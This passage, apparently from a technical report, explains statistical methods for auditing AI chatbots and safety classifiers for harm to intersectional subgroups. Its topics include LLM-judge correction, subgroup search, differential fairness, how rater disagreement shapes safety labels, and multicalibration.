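When ρ² is 0.4, the 100 human labels give about as precise an estimate as 156 human labels would without the judge. The margin of error around a 7% rate shrinks from 5 percentage points to 4, whereas labelling all 1,000 answers by hand would reduce it to 1.6. Arawjo suggests that a judge with ρ² below 0.4 is hardly worth the trouble, and that one below 0.2 is too poor to use.

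Uncorrected scores can produce false findings even when they agree closely with people's ratings. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, false findings were most common when standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect. A likely reason is that a small, consistent bias stands out more when there is little random noise. For yes-or-no labels, better agreement reduced false findings but didn't eliminate them.

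If the judge's bias depends on identity, a single correction for all outputs would average errors that differ between subgroups, and could make the estimated harm rate for disabled Dalit women too high or too low. The tester therefore needs a random sample of human labels from every subgroup. Even at Arawjo's minimum of 15 labels per subgroup, 32 subgroups require 480 labels, and a 50% gain in effective sample size would make each subgroup's 15 labels equivalent to only about 23.

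## Finding harmed subgroups among very many combinations

A tester can estimate a subgroup's harm rate only after deciding to look at that subgroup, and the number of possible subgroups grows quickly as attributes are added. Five attributes with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 full combinations. Including groups defined by only some of the attributes, such as Dalit women of any age, brings the total to 3,124. Testers can limit the number of profiles they try, or use an algorithm to search the results for the groups that fare worst.

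### Covering designs

A covering design is a small set of profiles in which every pair of values from different attributes appears at least once. Five attributes with four values each have 160 such pairs (10 pairs of attributes, each with 16 pairs of values). Each profile contains 10 of them, so a tester needs at least 16 profiles, and 16 well-chosen ones are enough. The same attributes have 640 triples of values, and 64 profiles can cover them all. Software engineers use these designs to find bugs that appear only when certain settings occur together.

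In 2026, Bin, Choi and colleagues, in *Scalable Intersectional Bias Auditing in Vision-Language Models through Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, applied the method to models that answer questions about images. Their poster gives a small example, in which four profiles instead of eight cover every pair:

| Gender | Disability | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Yes | Thin |
| Man | No | Fat |
| Woman | Yes | Fat |
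| Woman | No | Thin |

Bin and colleagues used an image generator to draw people matching profiles built from six attributes: age, gender, location, appearance, disability, and race and ethnicity. They then asked a model whether, for example, the person was a child. They report that combinations of several attributes exposed biases that tests of one or two attributes missed. In the main example on their poster, however, the four probabilities that the model gave for "child" all lie between 0.001 and 0.094, so presumably none would have changed a yes-or-no answer. Some errors may also have occurred because the image generator failed to draw the person requested.

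Covering a pair of identities in a test does not measure how often the chatbot harms people who have both. A software bug usually appears every time the settings that cause it occur together, but a chatbot that harms 10% of deaf Dalit users would pass a single prompt nine times out of ten. A tester can find failures this frequent with relatively few prompts. Using 29 differently worded prompts per profile, or 464 in all, would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer to a profile with a 10% harm rate.

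Testers using small designs also can't separate some causes from others. In the four profiles above, one man is disabled and thin and the other is neither, while one woman is disabled but not thin and the other is thin but not disabled. A difference in results between the men and the women could therefore come from gender or from an interaction between disability and build. A tester looking for interactions needs more profiles than the minimum.

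### Searching a rich class of subgroups

Kearns and colleagues designed their audit for cases in which nobody can say in advance which groups matter. The tester still has to limit the search, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group "everyone it got wrong". Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a given type of rule can define from people's attributes. Together, these groups make up the subgroup class.

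The simplest class of subgroups contains every combination of attribute values. For example, Facebook's hate-speech policy protected any group defined entirely by protected attributes, such as race, sex and religion, according to a 2017 ProPublica investigation that Kearns and colleagues cite. Age was not a protected attribute, so the policy protected white men but not black children.

A richer class of subgroups uses linear thresholds, where each attribute is worth some points and the subgroup includes everyone whose total reaches a cut-off. Suppose being Dalit counts for 3 points, being disabled for 2 and being a woman for 2, with a cut-off of 5. The subgroup is then all Dalits who are disabled, female or both, which no single combination of values describes.

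A model passes the audit if, for every group in the class,

group's share of the population × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ,

where γ (gamma) is the tolerance. An audit of false positive rates counts only the truly negative cases in the group, as a share of the whole population.

A tester can estimate this score for a huge number of groups at once because it is an average over the whole dataset. Each added attribute at least doubles the number of groups, but the data needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes. The difficulty is the computing needed to find the worst group.

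### What the hardness theorem means

Suppose a model gives a bad outcome to 50% of all people, but to 70% of a group that makes up 20% of the population. The group's score is its share of the population times the gap between its rate and the overall rate, or 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Predicting "bad" for every member of the group and "good" for everyone else would be right for 70% of members and 55% of the others. That is 58% overall, which is 8 points better than tossing a coin.

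When the overall rate is one half, the advantage over a coin toss is twice the score. Finding the worst-treated group is therefore the same task as finding the rule that best predicts the model's decisions from people's attributes. Learning theorists call a version of this task weak agnostic learning. It is "weak" because a rule only has to do slightly better than chance, and "agnostic" because no rule in the class has to fit the data perfectly.

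Kearns and colleagues proved that an efficient method for either task would give an efficient method for the other. Theorists had already shown that the learning task is intractable in the worst case, even for simple combinations of attributes and linear thresholds. So under standard assumptions, no algorithm can find a badly treated group in every possible dataset in polynomial time.

Auditing can still work in practice. Programs learn useful rules from real data despite the same theorems, and a method that learns well on a particular dataset will also audit well on it. If the algorithm reports a harmed group, anyone can check the claim by counting, but the theorem means that when it reports none, it may have missed one.

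For small audits, the theorem hardly matters. A laptop can check all 3,124 groups from the five-attribute example almost instantly. Even 18 yes-or-no attributes give only about 387 million groups (3¹⁸, since each attribute can be yes, no or left open), which a tester with enough time could check one by one. With 50 attributes, for example, the search becomes infeasible.

### The auditor and the learner

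In their experiments, Kearns and colleagues used linear regression as the auditor. To audit false positives, it calculates how far the model's output is above or below the overall false positive rate for each case whose true label is negative. It then fits a regression that predicts this difference from the protected attributes, and reports everyone whose predicted difference is above zero as a group. It repeats the process with the signs reversed to find groups with unusually low rates. This works because adding up the differences within a group and dividing by the total number of cases gives the group's score, apart from its sign.

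Linear regression can miss intersectional harm because it predicts by adding up separate effects. If a classifier favours only black men and white women, as in the earlier example, every coefficient is zero and the auditor finds nothing, although black men alone have a score of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Adding a column for each pair of attributes would reveal the harm in this case, but not a harm that depends only on three attributes together.

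To correct a model as well as test it, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between the auditor and a "learner" that trains classifiers. In each round, the auditor looks for the group that the classifiers trained so far, taken together, treat worst. If that group's score exceeds γ, the learner trains the next classifier to minimise its errors plus a penalty for how it treats that group. For example, if the group had too many false positives, further ones are penalised more heavily. The result is a mixture of all the trained classifiers. The system picks one at random for each decision, so the same person could get a different answer on a second try.

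One version of the game provably gets close to the best possible result in 4√n × ln(2/δ) / ν⁴ rounds, where n is the number of records, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and ν is how close the result must be. With 1,994 records and both δ and ν set at 0.05, that is about 105 million rounds. The proof also assumes that both players can solve their problems perfectly, which the hardness theorem gives reason to doubt. The experiments used a simpler version, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past moves. This version runs much faster but isn't guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time.

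### The Communities and Crime experiment

Kearns and colleagues tried the game on data about 1,994 American communities. The learner had to predict whether a community was in the top 30% for violent crime, so a classifier that always predicted "no" would be wrong 30% of the time. The auditor could define subgroups using any linear threshold over 18 attributes, mostly the racial make-up of the residents and the police, and the incomes of different racial groups. The subgroups therefore consisted of whole communities rather than individual people.

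Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds. The available trade-offs ranged from about 12% error with a worst group score of 0.025 to about 21% error with no measured unfairness.

The follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, reports a good compromise between these extremes. On the same data, the game reduced the worst score from 0.026 to less than 0.005. For a group whose low-crime communities make up a tenth of the data, that reduces the gap in false positive rates from 26 percentage points to less than 5. But the error rate rose from 12% to 16%, which is about 80 more misclassified communities.

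A low score could also mean that the auditor had missed a worse group. The follow-up checked for this by scoring all 400 groups in a grid based only on the percentages of white and black residents. At the start, 61% of these groups scored above 0.02. After about 1,300 rounds, none scored above 0.0028. This result is reassuring about the regression auditor with two attributes, but the study did not repeat the check with all 18.

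The game worked less smoothly on other data. On Adult, a set of American census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000, it had not settled after about 180,000 rounds, although it produced some useful compromises along the way. On records of 396 students, it eliminated the measured unfairness while raising the error rate by 2 points, but with so few students, that result may not hold for new ones.

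### What the size weighting lets through

Because of the size weighting, very different situations can get the same score:

| Group's share of users | Gap | Score | Extra people harmed per 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 point | 0.003 | 300 |
| 1% | 30 points | 0.003 | 300 |

The score measures how many more people in the group are harmed than the overall rate predicts. A developer who wants to reduce total harm could reasonably treat the two cases alike. But the extra harm affects 1 in 100 members of the large group and 30 in 100 members of the small one.

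At a tolerance of 0.005, a model could harm every member of a group that makes up 0.5% of users and still pass. Hispanic women over 80 were only 0.12% of the hospital patients in the previous section, so harm to them alone could never make a model fail.

Kearns and colleagues defend the weighting by arguing that tiny groups are hard to measure. This difficulty is a good reason not to claim that a model is safe for such groups, but a pass under this rule could easily give that impression. Testers who use the score should at least state the size below which no group could have failed.

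### Differential fairness

*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* objects that the weighting discounts minorities, who often face the most discrimination. It proposes a measure called differential fairness, which ignores group size. For every outcome y and every two groups i and j, it requires that

e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | group i) / P(y | group j) ≤ e^ε.

Epsilon (ε) is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups' rates. If all groups have the same rates, ε is 0. The American 80% guideline corresponds to an ε of 0.22.

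Suppose a population has two groups, and a system approves 80% of the first and 10% of the second. The ratio of the approval rates is 8, so ε is ln 8, or about 2.08, however small the second group is. The size-weighted score for the second group is 0.175 if it makes up half the population but 0.007 if it makes up 1%.

The measure also shows how much single-attribute comparisons can understate a gap. Dropping an attribute can never raise the largest ratio between groups. In the Adult data, that ratio is 2.8 between women and men, 5.8 between combinations of race and gender, and 7.2 when nationality is added.

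The main drawback of differential fairness is that it needs enough people in every group, while the size-weighted score needs a large dataset overall. In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) counted the people in each group of the Adult data. The smallest group has 9,216 people when the data is divided by gender, 963 when nationality (American or not) is added, and 5 when race is also added.

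If one of those small groups has no harms, the ratio becomes infinite. A common remedy is to add 1 to the count of each outcome in every group, but this can mislead too. If none of six women were harmed, their adjusted rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. A group of 600 people with 12 harms has an adjusted rate of 2.2%. The women would then appear almost six times as likely to be harmed, although none of them were. Foulds and colleagues recommend Bayesian models instead, including one that pulls each group's estimate towards the sum of its separate effects, like the partial pooling described earlier.

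Ratios also exaggerate differences between very low rates. Harm rates of 0.1% and 0.01% have the same ratio as rates of 50% and 5%, but the second difference is 500 times as large in percentage points. For rare harms, a tester should look at both the ratio and the difference.

Training a model to satisfy differential fairness reduces its accuracy somewhat. On the Adult income data, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.1%, and the F1 score for identifying high earners fell from 0.60 to 0.47. The largest ratio between subgroups' outcome rates fell from 5.2 to 1.5 when calculated from the model's predicted probabilities, but only from 8.3 to 5.0 when calculated from its yes-or-no decisions, which are what people experience. The results were better on the COMPAS reoffending data, where accuracy fell from 70.0% to 68.6% and the ratio based on decisions fell from 2.5 to 1.2.

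The original measure compares how often groups receive each outcome, whether or not it is correct. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes extensions that compare error rates, including false positive rates. These extensions would suit an audit of a safety filter.

### An audit of a chatbot, step by step

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot gives harmful answers for some combination of gender, age, caste, disability and language, each with four possible values. The tester writes 20,000 prompts with varied wording and draws each prompt's five values independently at random. Each of the 1,024 full combinations gets about 20 prompts.

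The tester labels each answer as harmful or not under a fixed rule, then splits the prompts into two halves of 10,000. Prompts that share a biography or a template must go into the same half. Otherwise, a quirk of one biography could appear in both halves and be mistaken for a confirmed pattern.

The auditor searches only the first half. Suppose the chatbot really harms 10% of deaf Dalit women and 2% of everyone else, or about 2.1% overall. On average, the first half would show this:

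| Group | Prompts | Harm rate | Size-weighted score | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf Dalit women | 156 | 10% | 0.0012 | 6.9 |
| All deaf Dalits | 625 | 4% | 0.0012 | 3.4 |
| All Dalits | 2,500 | 2.5% | 0.0009 | 1.5 |

The size-weighted scores are so close that the group the auditor reported would depend on chance. Dividing each gap by its standard error separates the groups much better. The auditor should also set a minimum group size, say 100 prompts, because three harms occurring by chance in a group of ten prompts would put that group about six standard errors above the average. That minimum leaves 820 groups, each defined by one, two or three attributes.

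The simple regression auditor would do badly here because it would find small separate effects for being deaf, Dalit or a woman, and report everyone with at least one of these attributes. That group makes up 58% of the prompts and has a harm rate of 2.2%, barely above the average. With only 820 groups, the tester can avoid this problem by checking each one.

The tester then measures only the reported group in the second half. If the finding is real, about 16 of the 156 prompts will lead to harm, compared with about 3 at the overall rate. Eight or more harms would occur only about 2% of the time by chance alone, but more than 98% of the time if the true rate were 10%. This is a single comparison, so it needs no correction for the 820 groups in the search. The tester reports the rate from the second half.

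The tester chose each group's share of the prompts in this test. Deaf Dalit women make up 1.6% of the prompts but probably far less of the chatbot's users. To estimate how many people the chatbot harms, the tester would have to reweight the results by the real size of each group.

### Learned search

With 20 or more attributes, most combinations never appear in the data, so neither counting nor regression can measure them directly. *Intersectional Unfairness Discovery* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a generative model to propose combinations likely to do badly.

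They first trained an ordinary classifier and recorded its average loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) for each combination in the data. They then trained a second model to predict this loss from the attributes. The generator learned which combinations occur in the data, and was then rewarded for proposing ones with a high predicted loss. Another term in its objective rewarded variety, so that it would not keep proposing the same few groups.

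Xu and colleagues tested the method on 200,000 photographs of faces with 20 yes-or-no attributes, which allow about a million combinations, and on online comments with 25 attributes, which allow about 34 million. They left some combinations out of the generator's training data. The generator found many more high-loss combinations than a search based on decision trees did, including some of those left out, which suggests that it had learned a real pattern. But many combinations probably occur in only a few photographs or comments, so a high loss on them can be due to chance.

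The generator also proposed combinations that didn't occur in the data. Xu and colleagues turned these into prompts for LLaMA, GPT and the image generator Midjourney. In one test, they asked LLaMA for an opinionated comment containing the words "male", "female", "bisexual", "christian", "muslim", "black" and a few others. The average loss on its comments was 1.43, compared with about 0.2 for the original data. For images of a man with a big nose, bushy eyebrows, grey hair and high cheekbones, the loss was 0.62, compared with about 0.15.

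These results are weak evidence of harm to intersectional subgroups. The LLaMA prompt lists groups for a comment to mention, so it can combine groups, such as Christians and Muslims, that one person would not ordinarily belong to. Many of the facial attributes, such as bushy eyebrows, are not identities people usually face discrimination for. The loss measures how badly a separate classifier handled the new text or images, and it may be high only because they differ from the classifier's training data. The method is more promising for suggesting which groups to test properly.

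Later work on generative models has mostly searched fewer attributes at a time. HINTER, the word-swapping tool by Souani and colleagues, changes at most two at once. *BiasConnect* (2025) maps how pairs of biases interact in image generators, and notes that most AI research still treats disadvantages as if they simply added up.

### Use in safety evaluations

The two main methods for auditing many groups both date from 2018. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), still lists them among the representative approaches to intersectional fairness. The papers that introduced the methods tested them on crime statistics, census records, court data and student results. Among the later studies, Xu and colleagues' classifier for toxic comments is the closest to a safety system, and none of these studies searched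 for harmed subgroups in a developer's own safety evaluation.

A developer could try the chatbot audit above with existing tools, and 20,000 prompts is a modest number for a large company. The main obstacle is that most safety evaluations don't record who the user is supposed to be, so an auditor has no attributes to search.

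## Whose judgement of harm the labels record

A harm rate also depends on who decides which outputs are harmful. Developers often ask several people to rate each output and keep the majority's judgement as its label. If members of a subgroup consistently see a harm that most other raters miss, that harm will be missing from the labels an auditor later searches.

### How a majority vote erases a consistent minority

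Suppose ten people rate 100 answers that each contain a veiled caste insult. Two of the raters are Dalit women, and both mark all 100 answers as harmful. Each of the other eight notices the insult in a random 20% of the answers. An answer gets the label "harmful" if at least six raters choose it, so at least four of the other eight have to agree with the Dalit women.

| Way of counting | Harm rate |
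|---|---|
| The two Dalit women's ratings | 100% |
| The other eight raters' ratings | 20% |
| Average of all ratings | 36% |
| Majority label | 6% |

The majority label gives a lower harm rate than either set of raters does, and a larger panel would lower it further. With 100 raters in the same proportions, 31 of the other 80 would have to notice the same insult for a majority, and almost no answer would be labelled "harmful".

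Majority voting works well when raters disagree only by accident. If all ten raters could recognise the insult but each overlooked it 20% of the time, the majority label would miss only about 3% of the harmful answers. But majority voting also overrules the minority when the disagreement is not accidental.

### Ratings of chatbot conversations

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed 101,286 ratings of 1,340 conversations from the DICES dataset. In each conversation, a person tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The 252 raters, in the United States and India, answered 16 to 24 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "unsafe" answer made the rater's overall rating of that conversation "unsafe".

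In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 people who rated the conversation, 61 called it unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters but 36% of the 25 White raters. A panel of only White raters would not have labelled it unsafe.

Homan and colleagues fitted multilevel models with a separate baseline for each rater and conversation. One model adds up the effects of race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection. Another also includes interactions between race and each of the other four factors. Both place ratings on a hidden scale from safe to unsafe, where one unit is the standard deviation of the random variation in a single rating.

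In the additive model, women were 0.22 units stricter than men, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.46. The model with interactions gives a different gap for each racial or ethnic group:

| Raters | How much stricter women were than men |
|---|---|
| South Asian | +0.69 |
| Indigenous | +0.37 |
| White | +0.24 |
| Latine | +0.21 |
| Black | −0.04 |
| East Asian | −0.52 |

East Asian women were more lenient than East Asian men, but the single figure for gender hides this difference. The evidence for this interaction is fairly good because its interval (−1.46 to −0.08) excludes zero, whereas the interval for South Asian women (−0.14 to 1.04) includes zero.

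Individuals differed more than these groups did. Among raters with the same recorded attributes, the standard deviation was about 0.81 units, so two of them would typically differ by about 0.9, more than any gap in the table. In a random pair of one East Asian woman and one East Asian man, the woman would be the stricter rater about a third of the time. (The published table gives this spread as 2.25, apparently the exponential of 0.81. Another table lists a correlation of 1.013, which is impossible unless it is an exponential too.)

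Adding the interactions improved the model only slightly. The share of variation explained by the recorded attributes and the round of data collection rose from 28% to 30%, and the unexplained variance between raters fell by about a fifth.

Homan and colleagues conclude that race affects ratings only in combination with other factors, but their additive model contradicts this. In that model, South Asian raters were 1.12 units stricter than White raters (interval 0.78 to 1.48). Part of that gap may come from differences between countries, which the model leaves out.

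Some of the other combined effects are estimated from very few people. Indigenous raters reacted most strongly to severity, with an estimated 20% chance of calling a benign conversation unsafe and a 53% chance for an extreme one. For White raters, the difference was only 11 percentage points. But the study had only ten Indigenous raters and 24 East Asian raters, and the large number of ratings can't make up for that.

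### Thirty groups of raters for generated images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited a more balanced panel for their DIVE dataset. It has 637 raters, spread almost evenly over 30 combinations of two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups. (An early analysis counted 630.) Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with their prompts. The raters scored how harmful they found each image themselves and how harmful others would find it, from 0 to 4:

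| Raters | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Generation Z | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Generation X | 0.96 | 1.27 |

The gaps by gender and ethnicity shrink when people judge harm to others, so the wording of the question affects how much disagreement a tester finds. The groups' scores also overlap heavily. A Black rater would give a higher personal score than a White rater about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

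Rastogi and colleagues tested whether members of a group share a view by dividing the agreement within the group by its agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.04 for Generation Z and 1.12 for Black raters, but 1.38 for Black raters in Generation Z. Black millennials had the next highest ratio, 1.29. Of the 31 combinations of two attributes, only these two remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Even among Black raters in Generation Z, agreement was only 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. In Generation X, East Asian raters and Latinx raters each agreed less within their own group than with outsiders.

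The researchers also simulated panels of five, comparing panels from one group with panels from outside it. Among the 450 images about bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each tended to flag 24 to 28 that the other panel passed. A developer who recruited from only one group could miss about 6% of the images this way.

Experts can also miss harms that a diverse panel identifies. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 25% of cases, most raters trained in safety policy called an image safe while the diverse panel found it unsafe. With chatbot conversations, the experts had been stricter than the diverse raters. The researchers didn't record the experts' identities, so they can't separate the effect of training from that of background. They also favoured images on which earlier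 raters had disagreed, so ordinary outputs would probably divide people less.

### Careless raters and dissenting raters

A rater who disagrees with everyone may have noticed something the others missed, or may be clicking at random. To help tell these apart, the DIVE researchers mixed in five plainly harmless images, such as an Irish dog for the prompt "Photo of an Irish dog". They excluded 20 people who had completed too few tasks, then flagged raters who failed the harmless-image checks, finished in under 20 minutes, wrote almost no comments, contradicted themselves or chose "not harmful" very often. Someone read each flagged rater's answers before deciding whether to keep them. The full dataset has 35,164 ratings and the main analysis uses 31,980, so these checks apparently removed about 9%.

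None of those checks measures agreement with other raters. Homan and colleagues did treat unusually frequent disagreement as a warning sign, along with repetitive answers and odd completion times, and removed 31 people after a manual review. Members of a subgroup with a distinctive view will trigger that warning more often, even if they work carefully. A tester can guard against this by counting how many people the filter removes from each subgroup and by checking whether the raters who disagree with the majority agree with one another, which people clicking at random would not.

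Careful raters also disagree for reasons unrelated to identity. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues read the 5,372 comments that DIVE's raters left. Some raters objected to distorted faces or to images that didn't match the prompt, and one worried that viewers would mistake red paint for blood. The sample is uneven, since a third of the raters wrote no comments and 90 raters wrote at least a third of them.

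### What to do with divided labels

The most direct remedy is to report a separate harm rate for each group of raters. In the caste example, a reader would see 100% and 20% instead of 6%. But the rate for a small group can reflect just one person's judgement. Of the Black raters who saw the lynching conversation, 30% didn't call it unsafe, so a panel with one Black member would have had a 30% chance of recording that Black raters didn't consider it unsafe. DIVE has the same limitation for individual images, because each of its 30 groups supplied only about one rating per image. Its group averages over many images are much more reliable. Recruiting more people from a small group would help, but it means asking more of them to look at material that insults them.

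Identity is also only a rough guide to what a person thinks. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) cites studies in which people's earlier ratings or their values predicted their judgements better than demographic labels did. A developer who wants to predict how a particular person will rate an answer should therefore ask about more than race and gender. Group rates are still useful for showing whether a labelling rule repeatedly overrules the same people.

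Another option is to keep the whole distribution of ratings, such as "three of ten said harmful", instead of one label. This preserves information that even an average loses. In an example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated how offensive the same comment was. The men's and women's averages were identical, but the men all chose the middle of the scale or the step below it, while two women found the comment harmless and one found it extremely offensive.

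However, a distribution of votes without the voters' identities can't show why they disagreed. Three votes out of ten could come from two Dalit women and one other person who recognised an insult, or from three people who misread the answer. The developer still has to decide how many votes are enough to block an answer, and a threshold of six would bring back the majority label.

Giving affected groups more weight addresses that decision directly. The argument for it is that people who have heard an insult all their lives are better at recognising it. But the result depends heavily on the weight. In the caste example, with a weighted majority needed for the label "harmful", the harm rate would be:

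| Votes per Dalit woman | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 83% |

The ratings don't show which weight is right. Someone also has to decide who is affected, which is hard when an answer mentions several groups or none. Giving a person's ratings extra weight makes their mistakes affect the labels more, and it doesn't always make the labels stricter. In the DICES data, giving East Asian women more weight than East Asian men would tend to make the labels more lenient.

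The safest starting point for a safety evaluation is to report each group's rate separately, with its number of raters, because readers can then calculate any average or weighting themselves. Where one group consistently disagrees with the majority, a developer can send the disputed answers for closer review instead of settling the disagreement with a formula.

### LLM judges as stand-ins for rater groups

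Occhipinti and colleagues tested whose views LLM judges reproduce, using 23 open-weight models and 43,402 human ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were. When the prompt mentioned no identity, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. They were about equally close to men's and women's ratings.

The researchers measured similarity by how far ratings would have to move along the five-point scale to make two distributions match. The gap between White and Black raters was equivalent to moving about 19% of the ratings by one step for models trained to follow instructions, and about 36% for the versions without that training.

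Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group didn't solve the problem. In the instruction-trained models, it moved the ratings closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, where combining two attributes in the prompt made it worse. When told to answer as a woman, Llama 70B put an 84% probability on "not offensive at all" for the comment that divided the four women. However, the average text had only six ratings, so many of the human distributions came from one or two people, which is why the researchers stopped at two attributes.

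DIVE seems to show the opposite, but its comparison isn't a fair test. Rastogi and colleagues found that a small Gemma model's scores had a correlation of only 0.02 with human scores when the prompt mentioned no identity, but about 0.23 when it described the rater's gender, age and ethnicity. Only the prompt with an identity explained that 0 meant safe and 4 very unsafe, and that explanation alone could have caused the improvement.

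In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a test of whether a judge can replace a human rater. The test repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much disagreement grows. The judge passes if the increase is no more than 10%, allowing for chance. In simulations with two camps of raters, a judge that followed the larger camp usually passed, but when that camp dominated the panel, a judge that followed the smaller one rarely did.

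The same thing can happen with real ratings. Omar and colleagues tested 11 judges on 300 DICES conversations, and four passed when the whole panel of raters was used: Gemma-3-12B, Gemini-3.1-Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. When they repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, only Gemma passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Human agreement on these conversations was 0.20, the lowest level at which the researchers recommend the test, so small differences between judges may not mean much.

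Combining several LLM judges may not help if they share a blind spot. *StereoTales* (2026) compared 23 models with 247 British raters on the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotypes. The models' average scores correlated with the raters' at 0.64, but the models used the most severe score only about a third as often. The gap between models and people varied with the attribute being stereotyped, in a similar pattern for American, European and Chinese models. The choice of judge matters more on broader questions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were fairly consistent with themselves but often disagreed with one another about safety and cultural sensitivity.

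Each of Omar and colleagues' 13 groups is defined by a single attribute, so even Gemma passed only a single-axis test. It could still be wrong about what Latinx women or older Black men find harmful. All 104 raters in this part of DICES rated every conversation, so researchers could run the same test on any combination of attributes shared by at least three raters, though results from such small groups would be weak evidence about anyone else.

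## How multicalibration makes predicted risks accurate within subgroups

Once outputs have labels, developers can use them to train a safety classifier, which estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. Suppose a classifier gives each of 400 chatbot answers a 20% risk, and 80 of them are in fact harmful. Its predictions are calibrated, but the true risk could still vary greatly between users:

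| Answers to | Number | Harmful | True risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalit women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 20% |
| Dalit men | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Other women | 100 | 10 | 10% | 20% |
| Other men | 100 | 10 | 10% | 20% |

If the developer blocks answers with a predicted risk of 30% or more, all 40 harmful answers to Dalit women get through. Ordinary calibration doesn't reveal the problem because the classifier overestimates the risk for other castes by enough to offset its underestimate for Dalit women. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in general terms.

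### What multicalibration requires

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard. The developer chooses a class of groups, which may overlap, such as every combination of up to four attribute values. A classifier is multicalibrated with tolerance α if, for every group S in the class and every predicted risk v,

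|true risk among members of S whose prediction is v − v| ≤ α.

The definition exempts up to a fraction α of each group, because some predictions may apply to too few people to check. If the tolerance is 5 percentage points and Dalit women are one of the groups in the class, the classifier above fails, because their true risk is 20 points higher than predicted.

Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement that looks only at each group's average:

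|average true risk in S − average prediction in S| ≤ α.

Suppose a classifier only has to get the average risk right within each subgroup, and every answer given to Dalit women has a true risk of 40%. The classifier could assign a risk of 0% to a random half of those answers and 80% to the other half. The average would be exactly right, but every prediction would be off by 40 points.

Multiaccuracy can still be useful. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) developed a correction method for it in *Multiaccuracy*. The method can improve accuracy for groups such as Black women even without explicit data on race or gender, presumably because other features partly reveal these attributes.

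Both standards depend on which groups are in the class. The earlier chatbot gave dangerous answers to 9% of Dalit women and of men of other castes, but to 1% of everyone else. A classifier that predicts a 5% risk for every answer is perfectly calibrated for women, for men, for Dalits and for other castes. If the class contains only those four groups, the classifier is multicalibrated but wrong about every combination of gender and caste. To protect Dalit women reliably, the developer has to include them in the class as a separate group.

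### The correction algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that corrects any set of predictions:

1. Sort the predictions into narrow bands, for example 10 points wide.
2. Pick a group in the class and a band, and compare the average prediction there with the share of cases that turned out to be harmful. Skip combinations with too few cases.
3. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, add it to every prediction in that group and band, keeping the results between 0 and 100%.
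4. Repeat until no group and band has too large a gap. Then give everyone in the same band that band's average prediction.

Suppose the class for the 400 answers contains three overlapping groups: everyone, Dalits and women. For simplicity, each predicted value counts as its own band.

| Answers to | True risk | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalit women | 40% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
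| Dalit men | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Other women | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Other men | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

At the start, the predictions are correct on average across the whole population, but 10 points too low for Dalits and 5 points too low for women. In round 1, the algorithm corrects the largest gap by raising all predictions for Dalits to 30%. This makes the prediction for Dalit men worse, because their true risk is 20%.

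In round 2, the algorithm checks women in the 30% band. The only women there are Dalit, and 40% of their answers are harmful, so the algorithm raises their prediction to 40%. This corrects the error for Dalit women, although the class doesn't list them, because round 1 happened to separate them from other women. In the 9% and 1% example, the algorithm would have stopped before making any correction.

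The process takes two more rounds. Round 3 lowers the predicted risk for everyone in the 20% band to 10%, and round 4 lowers it to 20% for the Dalits who are still at 30%, all of whom are men.

To use the result on new answers, a developer has to save the corrections as a list and apply them in the same order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes. When groups are defined by identity, the developer must also know or infer whether each new user is, for example, a Dalit woman, and so needs identity data for as long as the classifier is in use.

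### Why the algorithm stops

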